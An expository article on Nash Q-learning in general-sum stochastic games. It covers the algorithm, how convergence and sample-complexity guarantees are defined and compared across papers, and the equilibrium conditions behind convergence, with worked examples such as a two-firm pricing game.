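# Sample-complexity bounds for Nash Q-learning in general-sum stochastic games

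## Stochastic games and Nash Q-learning

In Nash Q-learning, several players, each with its own rewards, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment whose rules they don't know at the start. As they play, they update estimates of what each combination of actions is worth to each player. They value a future situation by what they would earn there in a Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for every player such that no player can gain by changing only its own. Hu and Wellman proposed the method in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1998) and gave it its standard form in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). A sample-complexity bound for such a method is an upper limit on the amount of play the players need before they do nearly as well as a stated standard, with a stated probability.

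### Stochastic games

A stochastic game, or Markov game, moves between states. In each state, all players choose an action at the same time. The state and the joint action (one action for each player) determine every player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 for two players with opposed interests (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, treated any number of players with any rewards. His example was firms that compete for a market over many periods, where the next game they face depends partly on chance and partly on what they do now.

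A version with two firms is small enough to solve by hand. The market is either strong or weak. In a strong market each firm either holds its price or cuts it, with these results:

| Firm 1, firm 2 | Reward to firm 1 | Reward to firm 2 | Chance that the market stays strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| hold, cut | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| cut, hold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| cut, cut | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

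In a weak market each firm earns 0.2 whatever it does, and the market recovers with probability 0.5. The game is general-sum because the firms' interests are neither identical nor opposed. Both firms prefer both holding to both cutting, but each would earn the most this period by being the only one to cut.

A stochastic game consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, state s and joint action a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). It reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one player, and to a repeated game when there is only one state.

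### Policies, values and equilibria

A stationary policy πᵢ assigns to each state a probability distribution over player i's actions. Policies have to allow randomness because some one-shot games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium in fixed actions. The value of a state to player i, when the players follow policies π, is the total reward that player i can expect from there on. In discounted play the game never ends, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1:

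vᵢ(s, π) = E( rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ), starting from s₀ = s.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and both firms always hold. The values of the two states then satisfy

v(strong) = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 v(strong) + 0.1 v(weak)),
v(weak) = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 v(strong) + 0.5 v(weak)),

which gives about 7.16 for a strong market and 6.22 for a weak one.

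A Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its value in any state by changing only its own policy. Always holding is an equilibrium. A firm that cuts once earns 0.9 now instead of 0.8 but makes a weak market more likely, so its total falls from 7.16 to 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 7.16 + 0.5 × 6.22), or about 6.92. In a discounted game, if no single deviation raises a player's value, no sequence of deviations does either. Always cutting is also an equilibrium, but under it a strong market is worth only 3.21 to each firm, less than half its value when both always hold.

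Fink proved that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium in stationary policies. The proof first fixes all players' policies and considers the best each player could achieve against the others. For each player this is a one-player problem, and the operator that solves it is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses at the values closer together by a fixed factor below 1. Exactly one set of values therefore solves the problem. Fink then maps each profile of policies to the set of best replies against it and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which yields a profile where every player's policy is a best reply to the others. The proof gives no procedure for finding an equilibrium, and the contraction holds only while the other players' policies stay fixed.

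Finite-horizon play is simpler because one can work backwards from the end. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013; first presented in 2000) sets out the procedure. At the last step, the players face a one-shot game in each state with the immediate rewards as payoffs, and the procedure picks a Nash equilibrium of each game. One step earlier, it adds the expected value of what follows to each reward, picks an equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game, and so on back to the start. The proof is by induction. Play from the next step onwards is already an equilibrium, so no player gains by deviating later. Deviating at the current step doesn't help either, because the players are in equilibrium for payoffs that include the expected value of later play.

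With the two firms and no discounting, both cut in the last period, so a strong market is worth 0.5 to each firm and a weak one 0.2. One period earlier, each firm gets 1.27 if both hold, while a firm that cuts alone gets 1.25. Each gets 0.73 if both cut, while a firm that holds alone gets 0.65. Both holding and both cutting are therefore equilibria, and the procedure needs a rule for choosing between them. Kearns and colleagues show that any fixed rule leads to an equilibrium of the whole game, though different rules can lead to different equilibria. Policies must also depend on the time remaining, since the firms may hold in the next-to-last period and then cut in the last.

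Much of the later work on sample complexity uses an episodic form of this finite setting. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), for instance, the players play H steps from a fixed initial state and then start again, with a separate policy and value function for each step.

### Nash Q-values

A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. In a game the action becomes a joint action and the policy becomes an equilibrium. For a chosen Nash equilibrium π*, the Nash Q-value of player i is

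Qᵢ*(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′, π*),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The words "for a chosen Nash equilibrium" matter. As Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, point out, a change in how the players select equilibria changes the Q-values that follow. The discounted game between the two firms has one set of Nash Q-values for each of its two equilibria. In a strong market they are, for firm 1 and firm 2 in that order:

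| Firm 1, firm 2 | If both hold ever after | If both cut ever after |
|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | 7.16, 7.16 | 3.67, 3.67 |
| hold, cut | 6.32, 6.92 | 3.09, 3.69 |
| cut, hold | 6.92, 6.32 | 3.69, 3.09 |
| cut, cut | 6.18, 6.18 | 3.21, 3.21 |

Each column of pairs defines a one-shot game, called the stage game at that state. If the firms expect to hold in future, holding now is better for each of them, whatever the other does. If they expect to cut, the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma and cutting now is better for each. The two cases have the same rewards and transition probabilities and differ only in what the firms expect to do later.

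### From one learner to several

Q-learning for a single agent estimates Q-values without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities beforehand. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it moves the entry part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best entry at the new state:

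Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′ and the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Watkins and Dayan published the proof that the table converges to the true optimal values. The conditions, as Wu (2022) states them in lecture slides from MIT, are that the agent tries every state and action infinitely often and that the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the updates overcome any wrong starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the random noise die out. A rate of 1/k at the k-th visit satisfies both.

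The simplest extension of Q-learning to games would give each player its own table, indexed by its own actions, and treat the other players as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify two faults in this approach. One is that an action's value depends on what the others do. When firm 1 holds in a strong market, it earns 0.8 if firm 2 also holds and 0.3 if firm 2 cuts, so a single entry for "hold" averages the two payoffs with weights that change as firm 2 learns. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed rewards and transition probabilities, but here both change. Indexing the table by joint actions solves this problem, because the state and joint action together determine the expected reward and the next-state probabilities, however the players choose their actions.

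The other fault is the maximum. When a player's table covers joint actions, taking the largest entry at the next state assumes that the other players will do whatever is best for that player. Hu and Wellman replaced the maximum with the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, a substitution called the Nash backup.

Joint actions make the tables large. By Rawat's count, storage grows as the number of players times the number of states times the product of the players' numbers of actions. The two firms need 16 entries in total. Ten firms with two actions each would need 10,240 entries per state.

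### The algorithm, step by step

Each player keeps a table of Q-values for every player, including itself. In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998), a summary of a doctoral project on two-player games, the agent keeps one table for its own Q-values and one for the other agent's.

1. In state s every player chooses an action. All players observe the joint action a, all the rewards r₁, …, rₙ and the next state s′.
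2. Each player reads off the current estimates at s′ from all n tables. These are the payoffs of the stage game at s′.
3. Each player computes a Nash equilibrium of that stage game and the payoff it gives to every player. Write Nashᵢ(s′) for the payoff to player i.
4. For every player i, the entry for the state and joint action just played changes to

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α (rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′)).

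All other entries stay as they were.

The players need not know one another's reward functions in advance, but they must observe one another's rewards during play. A player needs these observations to maintain its tables for the other players, and it needs those tables to set up the stage game. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020), which builds on Nash Q-learning, makes the same assumption and notes that players with the same observations arrive at the same estimates. For this to hold, the players must also start from the same tables and pick the same equilibrium whenever a stage game has several.

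One update shows the arithmetic. Suppose the market is strong, firm 1 cuts, firm 2 holds, and the market stays strong. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. Partway through learning, the two tables for a strong market might read:

| Firm 1, firm 2 | Estimate for firm 1 | Estimate for firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| hold, cut | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| cut, hold | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| cut, cut | 3.5 | 2.5 |

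Firm 2 does better by cutting whichever action firm 1 takes (4.5 against 4.0, and 2.5 against 2.0). Firm 1's best reply to a cut is also to cut (3.5 against 3.0), so the stage game's only equilibrium is for both to cut, with payoffs of 3.5 and 2.5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.05 for firm 1 and 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.55 for firm 2. A learning rate of 0.5 moves each entry for "cut, hold" halfway to its target, so firm 1's rises from 3.0 to 3.525 and firm 2's from 2.0 to 2.275. If the update used firm 1's maximum payoff instead of its equilibrium payoff, firm 1's target would be 0.9 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.4. That target assumes that firm 2 holds, even though holding is worse for firm 2 by its own estimates.

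Shoham and colleagues object to the use of equilibrium here. They argue that a Nash equilibrium at best identifies conditions under which learning can stop and prescribes nothing before that point. They also ask why the equilibrium of a single stage game should matter to players in a long game. It matters when the Q-tables are correct because Nash Q-values already include future rewards, so the chosen equilibrium of the long game is also an equilibrium of each stage game that those values define. The objection is stronger while the tables are still wrong, since the players are solving games that differ, possibly by a lot, from the one they are in.

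### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample to a lemma used in the first convergence proof, from 1998, and proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. In the 2003 theorem, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the Nash Q-values of an equilibrium if the players visit every state and joint action infinitely often, the learning rates satisfy the two conditions from single-agent Q-learning, and every stage game that arises during learning meets certain restrictions on its equilibria.

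The visiting condition constrains how the players behave. In Medhin and colleagues' algorithm, the players draw their actions from the current stage-game equilibrium. If that equilibrium uses fixed actions, as in the worked update, the players choose a single joint action in that state and may never try the other three. To be sure of meeting the condition, they must sometimes choose other actions just to gather information.

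The theorem is asymptotic, so even when all its conditions are met, it describes only the limit and does not constrain any finite stretch of play. Two firms would satisfy the visiting condition if they tried "cut, hold" once in every million periods, or if they ignored the algorithm for the first billion periods and then began to follow it. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in their review of earlier work, separating results that assume a known game or unlimited data from results for an unknown game and limited data.

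Finite-sample guarantees are usually "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a PAC guarantee specifies how much data is enough for the result to be within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Both are necessary because a finite sample never determines an average exactly and may be unrepresentative.

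Estimating a single probability is the simplest case. Suppose the firms want to know how likely a strong market is to stay strong when both hold. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 observations. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952, whereas cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 1,199. The bounds for games also grow much faster as ε shrinks than as δ does.

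A bound for Nash Q-learning must account for every state and joint action, including those the players seldom reach. It must also account for targets that contain estimates, because these pass an error at one state to the states that lead to it. Zehfroosh and Tanner therefore let the number of steps depend on the number of states, the number of actions of each player, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The last term grows as the players give more weight to the distant future.

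## Deciding what the bound must guarantee

A PAC guarantee puts the result within ε of a target, and a game has several reasonable targets. Before proving a bound, one has to choose the target, how the players get their data, who directs their exploration, and the unit in which the bound is stated.

### Three criteria for success

Zehfroosh and Tanner compare what the players earn with what they would earn in a Nash equilibrium π*. Let 𝒜ₜ stand for the policies that the algorithm will follow from step t onwards, including any changes it makes as it learns. The ε-or-better criterion holds at step t if every player i satisfies

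vᵢ(sₜ, 𝒜ₜ) ≥ vᵢ(sₜ, π*) − ε,

where sₜ is the state at that step. The sample complexity is a number N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the criterion holds at all but N steps. Their bound for Delayed Nash Q-learning uses this definition. The N bad steps need not come first. Some may come late, when the players wander into an unfamiliar part of the game, and nothing tells the players that the last one is behind them.

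Liu and colleagues instead require the algorithm to stop and hand over a policy for each player. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i. The exploitability of π is the most that any one player could gain by changing only its own policy:

Expl(π) = maxᵢ ( max Vᵢ(s₁; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s₁; π) ),

where the inner maximum is over all policies πᵢ′ of player i, and s₁ is the state in which every episode starts. The output is an ε-Nash equilibrium if the players choose their actions independently and Expl(π) ≤ ε.

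Nash regret applies the same measure during learning. If the players use policies πᵏ in episode k, their regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Expl(π¹) + Expl(π²) + … + Expl(πᴷ).

Low regret means the players were close to equilibrium in most episodes, including those they used for exploration. Liu and colleagues' bound for games with any number of players covers both the output policy and the regret.

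### Why high payoffs are not enough

The ε-or-better criterion compares payoffs and does not consider deviations. A prisoner's dilemma with a single state shows the difference:

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| defect, defect | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each episode lasts one step. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 1. If both cooperate, each gets 3, so the ε-or-better criterion holds for every ε. But either player could gain 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 2, and cooperating for K episodes gives a Nash regret of 2K. The gain from defecting grows with the horizon. With γ = 0.9, a player who always defects against someone who always cooperates gets 50 instead of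 30.

An ε-Nash equilibrium can also fail the ε-or-better criterion. In the discounted game between the two firms, always cutting has zero exploitability, but a strong market is then worth only 3.21 to each firm, compared with 7.16 if both always hold. Always cutting therefore fails for any ε below 3.95 if π* is the holding equilibrium, while always holding passes if π* is the cutting equilibrium. As *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes, the equilibria of a general-sum game can differ in value, so a guarantee of this kind is incomplete unless it specifies the equilibrium.

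The appropriate criterion depends on who will use the policies. If one designer controls all the players and cares only about their rewards, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a good outcome, and the ε-or-better criterion rightly accepts it. If the players serve different owners who can change their own players' policies, the owners will keep the policies only if none of them can gain much by changing, so the bound must be on exploitability.

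The difference matters in zero-sum games too, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a learning algorithm for two-player games whose rewards always add up to the same constant. The algorithm controls one player and treats the other as an adversary. With high probability, after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and a few other parameters, the agent's expected average reward is within 2ε of the best it could have guaranteed against any adversary using policies whose average reward settles within a given time. Liu and colleagues remark that this guarantee uses a weaker definition of regret and implies no bound on the play needed to find a Nash equilibrium. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about regret in self-play, where one learner chooses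 the policies of both sides.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the adversary plays rock in every round, an agent that also plays rock ties every time and earns exactly its equilibrium value of zero. By the standard of average reward, it has nothing left to learn, but an opponent who switched to paper would beat it in every round. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the name "Nash-value regret" for the shortfall from the equilibrium value, which is easy to confuse with the Nash regret defined above. Here the Nash-value regret is zero, while the Nash regret grows by 1 per round.

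Exploitability comes in two versions. For zero-sum games, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the two players' exploitabilities and calls the total the duality gap. Liu and colleagues also use the sum for two-player zero-sum games, but for general-sum games they use the largest gain by any single player. With two players, the sum is at most twice the largest gain. To guarantee a sum of at most ε from a bound on the largest gain, one therefore has to run the algorithm at ε/2, which takes four times as much play if the bound grows as 1/ε².

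### From low regret to one good policy

A regret bound covers a sequence of policies, but a user usually wants only one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short method for converting a single learner's regret bound into a guarantee for one policy. The method also works for games because exploitability is never negative.

1. Run the algorithm for K episodes and keep the policies π¹, …, πᴷ.
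2. Draw one episode number k at random, with equal chances. The expected exploitability of πᵏ is the expected regret divided by K.
3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, πᵏ has an exploitability of at most E(Regret(K))/(Kδ).

Suppose the expected regret is at most 20√K. After 40,000 episodes it is at most 4,000, an average of 0.1 per episode. For δ = 0.1, the conversion guarantees only that the chosen policy has exploitability at most 1. Lowering that bound to 0.1 takes 4 million episodes, which is 1/δ² = 100 times as many, because the conversion uses only the mean. Liu and colleagues avoid the random draw by keeping upper and lower estimates of each player's value and returning the policy for which the two are closest.

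The players must draw the number k once and then keep to their own parts of πᵏ. If they drew a new common number before every episode, their choices would be correlated, and the result would not in general be a Nash equilibrium. Averaging each player's policies separately need not give an equilibrium either. For example, if each firm tosses a coin between its two equilibrium actions in the next-to-last period of the undiscounted game, holding earns it 0.96 and cutting earns it 0.99, so the coin toss is not a best reply.

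The conversion works if every episode starts in the same state or draws its starting state from the same distribution. Bai and Jin instead let an adversary choose each episode's starting state, so the average regret mixes exploitabilities measured at different states.

The reverse conversion, from a good output policy to low regret, weakens the guarantee more, because an algorithm may play very badly while it explores and still return an excellent policy. Suppose it needs C/ε² episodes to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, with each episode adding up to H to the regret, and the players then use the result for the rest of the K episodes. The total regret is at most HC/ε² + Kε. The best ε shrinks as K^(−1/3), so this bound grows as K^(2/3), which is faster than the √K that better methods achieve. Bai and Jin prove a regret bound of this order for their explore-then-exploit algorithm.

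### How the players get their data

In online play, the players start each episode at s₁ and see only the states that their actions and chance lead them to, so they must find a way to reach a distant state before they can learn about it. A simulator, or generative model, removes this difficulty by returning an independent sample of the next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. Chen and colleagues distinguish both settings from offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of past records.

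In the market example, 738 observations were enough to estimate one transition probability. Collecting them takes 738 queries to a simulator, or about 738,000 episodes of online play if the state occurs once in a thousand episodes.

Online bounds can nevertheless avoid any term for the rarest state if the guarantee concerns only the value at s₁. If no choice of policies reaches a state more than once in a thousand episodes, mistakes there change the value at s₁ by at most H/1000, so the players can leave the state poorly explored. A state that is rare only under the current policies still needs exploring, because a player who deviates may reach it easily and exploitability counts every deviation. Players therefore have to explore states that they would never visit in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues, who assume a simulator for their results on games, use a stricter definition and measure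 the largest exploitability over all starting states.

Some proofs for online play assume that every state can be reached. Bai and Jin report that Wei and colleagues assumed in 2017 that one player can reach every state whatever fixed policy the other follows. A cruder version assumes that each pair of state and joint action occurs with probability at least p, and the bound then contains a factor of 1/p. If reaching a state takes the one right joint action out of four at each of ten successive steps, uniformly random play gets there about once in a million episodes. A bound that looks polynomial when written in terms of 1/p may therefore grow exponentially with the length of the game.

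### Who explores and who sees the rewards

In Bai and Jin's self-play setting, the learner chooses both players' policies, so it can send them together to any joint action that needs more data. Zehfroosh and Tanner get similar coordination by assuming that both players run the same algorithm and see each other's rewards. Such bounds apply only while every player follows the prescribed algorithm, so they don't cover a firm that refuses to try an unprofitable price just to improve the estimates.

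An agent that controls only one player is in a much weaker position. Brafman and Tennenholtz observe that an adversary can influence which states the game reaches and may keep the agent from learning. To address this, their algorithm assumes the maximum reward for any joint action without enough data. An agent that follows the resulting plan either earns close to what it could guarantee or gains new information, but it cannot tell in advance which will happen.

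*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) sets a stricter goal by measuring regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, so the agent must also take advantage of a weak opponent. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) proves that no algorithm achieves this goal in every stochastic game, even when the opponent fixes its moves beforehand.

What the players observe also limits what they can learn. Unlike in a zero-sum game, a player in a general-sum game cannot work out the other's reward from its own, so a method that gives each player only its own reward cannot use the Nash backup and often aims at a different equilibrium. For example, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026), in which the agents build the output from their local histories, gives a bound for an approximate correlated equilibrium.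 In a correlated equilibrium, the players may coordinate through private recommendations that none of them gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but not vice versa, so this bound does not carry over to Nash equilibria.

### Episodes, steps and discounting

K episodes of H steps each amount to T = KH steps. Liu and colleagues' bound for general-sum games is of order

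H⁴S²A/ε² episodes,

where A is the number of joint actions and the expression leaves out constants and logarithms. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, list the same result with H⁵ in place of H⁴ because they count steps. Their own bound for general-sum games is H⁴SA/ε² steps, or H³SA/ε² episodes. A reader who compared the two published exponents of 4 directly would miss a factor of H.

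Changing the criterion can change the formula further. Bai and Jin's explore-then-exploit algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game in about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁶S²A/ε² steps. Li and colleagues list the same algorithm at H⁸S²A/ε³ steps because they count the steps until the average regret per episode falls to ε, which includes regret incurred during exploration. The algorithm's regret after T steps is on the order of (H⁵S²AT²)^(1/3). Dividing this regret by the number of episodes, T/H, and setting the result equal to ε gives T = H⁸S²A/ε³.

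Bounds for simulators may count samples for each combination of state, joint action and step. Chen and colleagues state one of about H³/ε² samples per combination. There are SAH combinations, so the total is about H⁴SA/ε². Symbols also vary between papers. Li and colleagues use T for the number of steps, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* uses it for the length of an episode, and Brafman and Tennenholtz use it for the time that a policy's average reward takes to settle.

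Discounted games have no H, but 1/(1 − γ) plays a similar part. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps is worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). Since γᴴ is at most e^(−(1−γ)H), this remainder is no more than ε once

H = (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/((1 − γ)ε)).

Zehfroosh and Tanner use this horizon in their proof. With ε = 0.1, it is 47 steps for γ = 0.9 and 691 for γ = 0.99. Apart from the logarithm, H in an episodic game corresponds to 1/(1 − γ) in a discounted one. Each is also the largest possible value in its type of game.

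The correspondence allows rough comparisons, but it doesn't convert a theorem about one setting into a theorem about the other. Discounted play never returns the players to a starting state. Episodic bounds also usually let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, which multiplies the number of distributions to learn by H. In both settings, ε is an absolute amount of reward, so ε = 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible value when H = 10 and 0.1% when H = 100. If the tolerance is instead a fixed fraction x of that value, then ε = xH, and Liu and colleagues' H⁴S²A/ε² becomes H²S²A/x².

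The table below lists what to establish about a published bound, with the answers for two bounds on general-sum games.

| What to establish | Possible answers | Zehfroosh and Tanner | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | ε-or-better payoffs, ε-Nash output, Nash regret | ε-or-better payoffs | ε-Nash output and Nash regret |
| Where it applies | States visited, starting state, all states | States visited, except at N steps | Fixed starting state |
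| Combining players' gaps | Each player, largest, sum | Each player's shortfall | Largest gain from deviating |
| Access to data | Online, simulator, assumed reachability, fixed records | Online | Online |
| Control of exploration | One learner for all, same algorithm for each, one player only | Same algorithm for each | One learner for all |
| Rewards observed | Everyone's, own only | Everyone's | Everyone's |
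| Unit | Steps, episodes, samples per entry | Steps | Episodes |
| Horizon | H, 1/(1 − γ) | 1/(1 − γ) | H |

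## Backing up Nash values, and when that works

The Nash backup uses the players' equilibrium payoffs in the next state's stage game as the value of that state. With one player, or with two players whose interests are opposed, each player has only one equilibrium payoff, and small errors in the estimates change it only slightly. In general-sum games, a player can have several equilibrium payoffs, and small errors can change them a lot.

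### One player and opposed players

A single player's backup takes the maximum entry in a list. If no entry changes by more than d, neither does the maximum, and if entries only rise, the maximum cannot fall.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the backup uses the largest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. This backup also has both properties, because a policy that guarantees v still guarantees at least v − d after every payoff changes by at most d. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game pays each player this guaranteed amount, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players compute.

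The backup then multiplies the next state's value by γ, so an error of d in the estimates becomes an error of at most γd. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single set of values from any starting point. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this argument for zero-sum games to Shapley's 1953 paper.

### Several equilibria with different payoffs

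In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use these payoffs in one of their experiments:

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
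| stag, stag | 4 | 4 |
| stag, hare | 0 | 3 |
| hare, stag | 3 | 0 |
| hare, hare | 3 | 3 |

This stag hunt has three equilibria. Both players can hunt the stag, which is worth 4 to each, or both can hunt a hare, which is worth 3 to each. In the third equilibrium, each player hunts the stag with probability 3/4, which is also worth 3 to each. If this is the stage game at the next state, that state's "Nash value" is 3 or 4 depending on the choice of equilibrium.

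The players may also choose different equilibria. If player 1 computes the stag equilibrium and player 2 the hare equilibrium, player 1 hunts the stag alone and gets 0. Their tables diverge too, because player 1 backs up a value of 4 and player 2 a value of 3, and from then on they solve different stage games. A shared selection rule prevents this, but Shoham and colleagues object that it amounts to an oracle that coordinates the players, which leaves it unclear why they would need to learn to coordinate.

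*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that even a game in which all players share one reward may have equilibria with different values, and that value iteration on it may fail to contract.

### Small errors, large jumps

Some jumps in value occur under every selection rule. Suppose only player 2 has a choice in some state. Going left gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of 0.5, while going right gives player 1 a reward of 0 and player 2 a reward of 0.5 + x. If x = −0.001, player 2 goes left and the state is worth 1 to player 1. If x = 0.001, player 2 goes right and the state is worth 0 to player 1. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games. Each game has only one equilibrium, so no selection rule can remove the jump.

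When x is close to 0, sampling noise moves player 2's estimates back and forth across the tie. The backed-up value for player 1 then alternates between 1 and 0, and the learning rate averages the two to about 0.5, even though neither equilibrium gives player 1 that value.

### Higher estimates can give lower values

Many learning algorithms start with estimates that are too high and let data bring them down, so that untried actions look attractive. For one player this is safe, because the largest of several overestimates is itself an overestimate. Equilibrium payoffs don't behave this way, as the following game shows:

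| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1, estimated | Player 1, true | Player 2, estimated and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| top, right | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| bottom, left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bottom, right | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No estimate is too low. In the estimated game, top is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to top is left, so the only equilibrium gives player 1 a value of 2. In the true game, bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to bottom is right, so the only equilibrium gives player 1 a value of 3. Overestimating the top row therefore lowers player 1's estimated value by 1.

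The error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and player 1 must decide in an earlier state whether to enter this game or take an alternative worth 2. Entering is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but the estimate is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so player 1 takes the alternative. The players may then never gather the data that would correct the estimate.

### Hu and Wellman's two conditions

Two kinds of equilibrium avoid these problems. A global optimum gives every player its highest payoff in the stage game. A saddle point is an equilibrium in which a player is never hurt when the others deviate. Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem assumes that one of the following holds throughout learning:

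- every stage game that the players meet has a global optimum, and they use it for the backup;
- every stage game that the players meet has a saddle point, and they use it for the backup.

The two firms from the first section give an example of each. If both expect to hold from then on, both holding is worth 7.16 to each in a strong market. That is the highest payoff in either firm's table, so both holding is a global optimum. If both expect to cut from then on, both cutting is worth 3.21 to each. A firm that cuts would get more, 3.69, if the other deviated to holding, so both cutting is a saddle point.

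It isn't enough for the true game to meet one of the conditions, because its estimate may meet neither. In the true game with rows top and bottom, the equilibrium at bottom and right is a global optimum because it gives players 1 and 2 their highest payoffs, 3 and 1. The estimated version has no global optimum, because player 1's highest payoff is at top and right, where player 2 gets 0. It has no saddle point either, because at its only equilibrium, top and left, player 2 gets 1 but would drop to 0 if player 1 deviated. The tables in the first section's worked update also meet neither condition, although they are estimates of the two firms' game.

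To see why the conditions are sufficient, take two stage games g and h with the same players and actions, and suppose that no payoff differs between them by more than d. Let σ be the equilibrium used in g and τ the one used in h, and write gᵢ(σ) for player i's expected payoff. If both equilibria are global optima, then

gᵢ(σ) ≤ hᵢ(σ) + d ≤ hᵢ(τ) + d.

The first inequality holds because the payoffs differ by at most d, and the second because nothing in h pays player i more than τ. If both are saddle points, the argument passes through a mixed profile in which player i follows σ and the others follow τ:

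gᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ gᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ≤ hᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) + d ≤ hᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) + d.

The first inequality holds because σ is a saddle point of g, so the others' deviation cannot hurt player i. The last inequality holds because τ is an equilibrium of h, so player i cannot gain by switching to σᵢ. In both cases, swapping the two games gives the opposite bound, so the values differ by at most d.

The rest of the argument is the same as for a single player. If two sets of Q-tables differ by at most d, their stage-game values also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting reduces it to at most γd. The backup is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. With γ = 0.9, 38 exact backups reduce an error of 5 to less than 0.1. Nash Q-learning uses samples instead of exact averages, and its shrinking learning rates average out the sampling noise.

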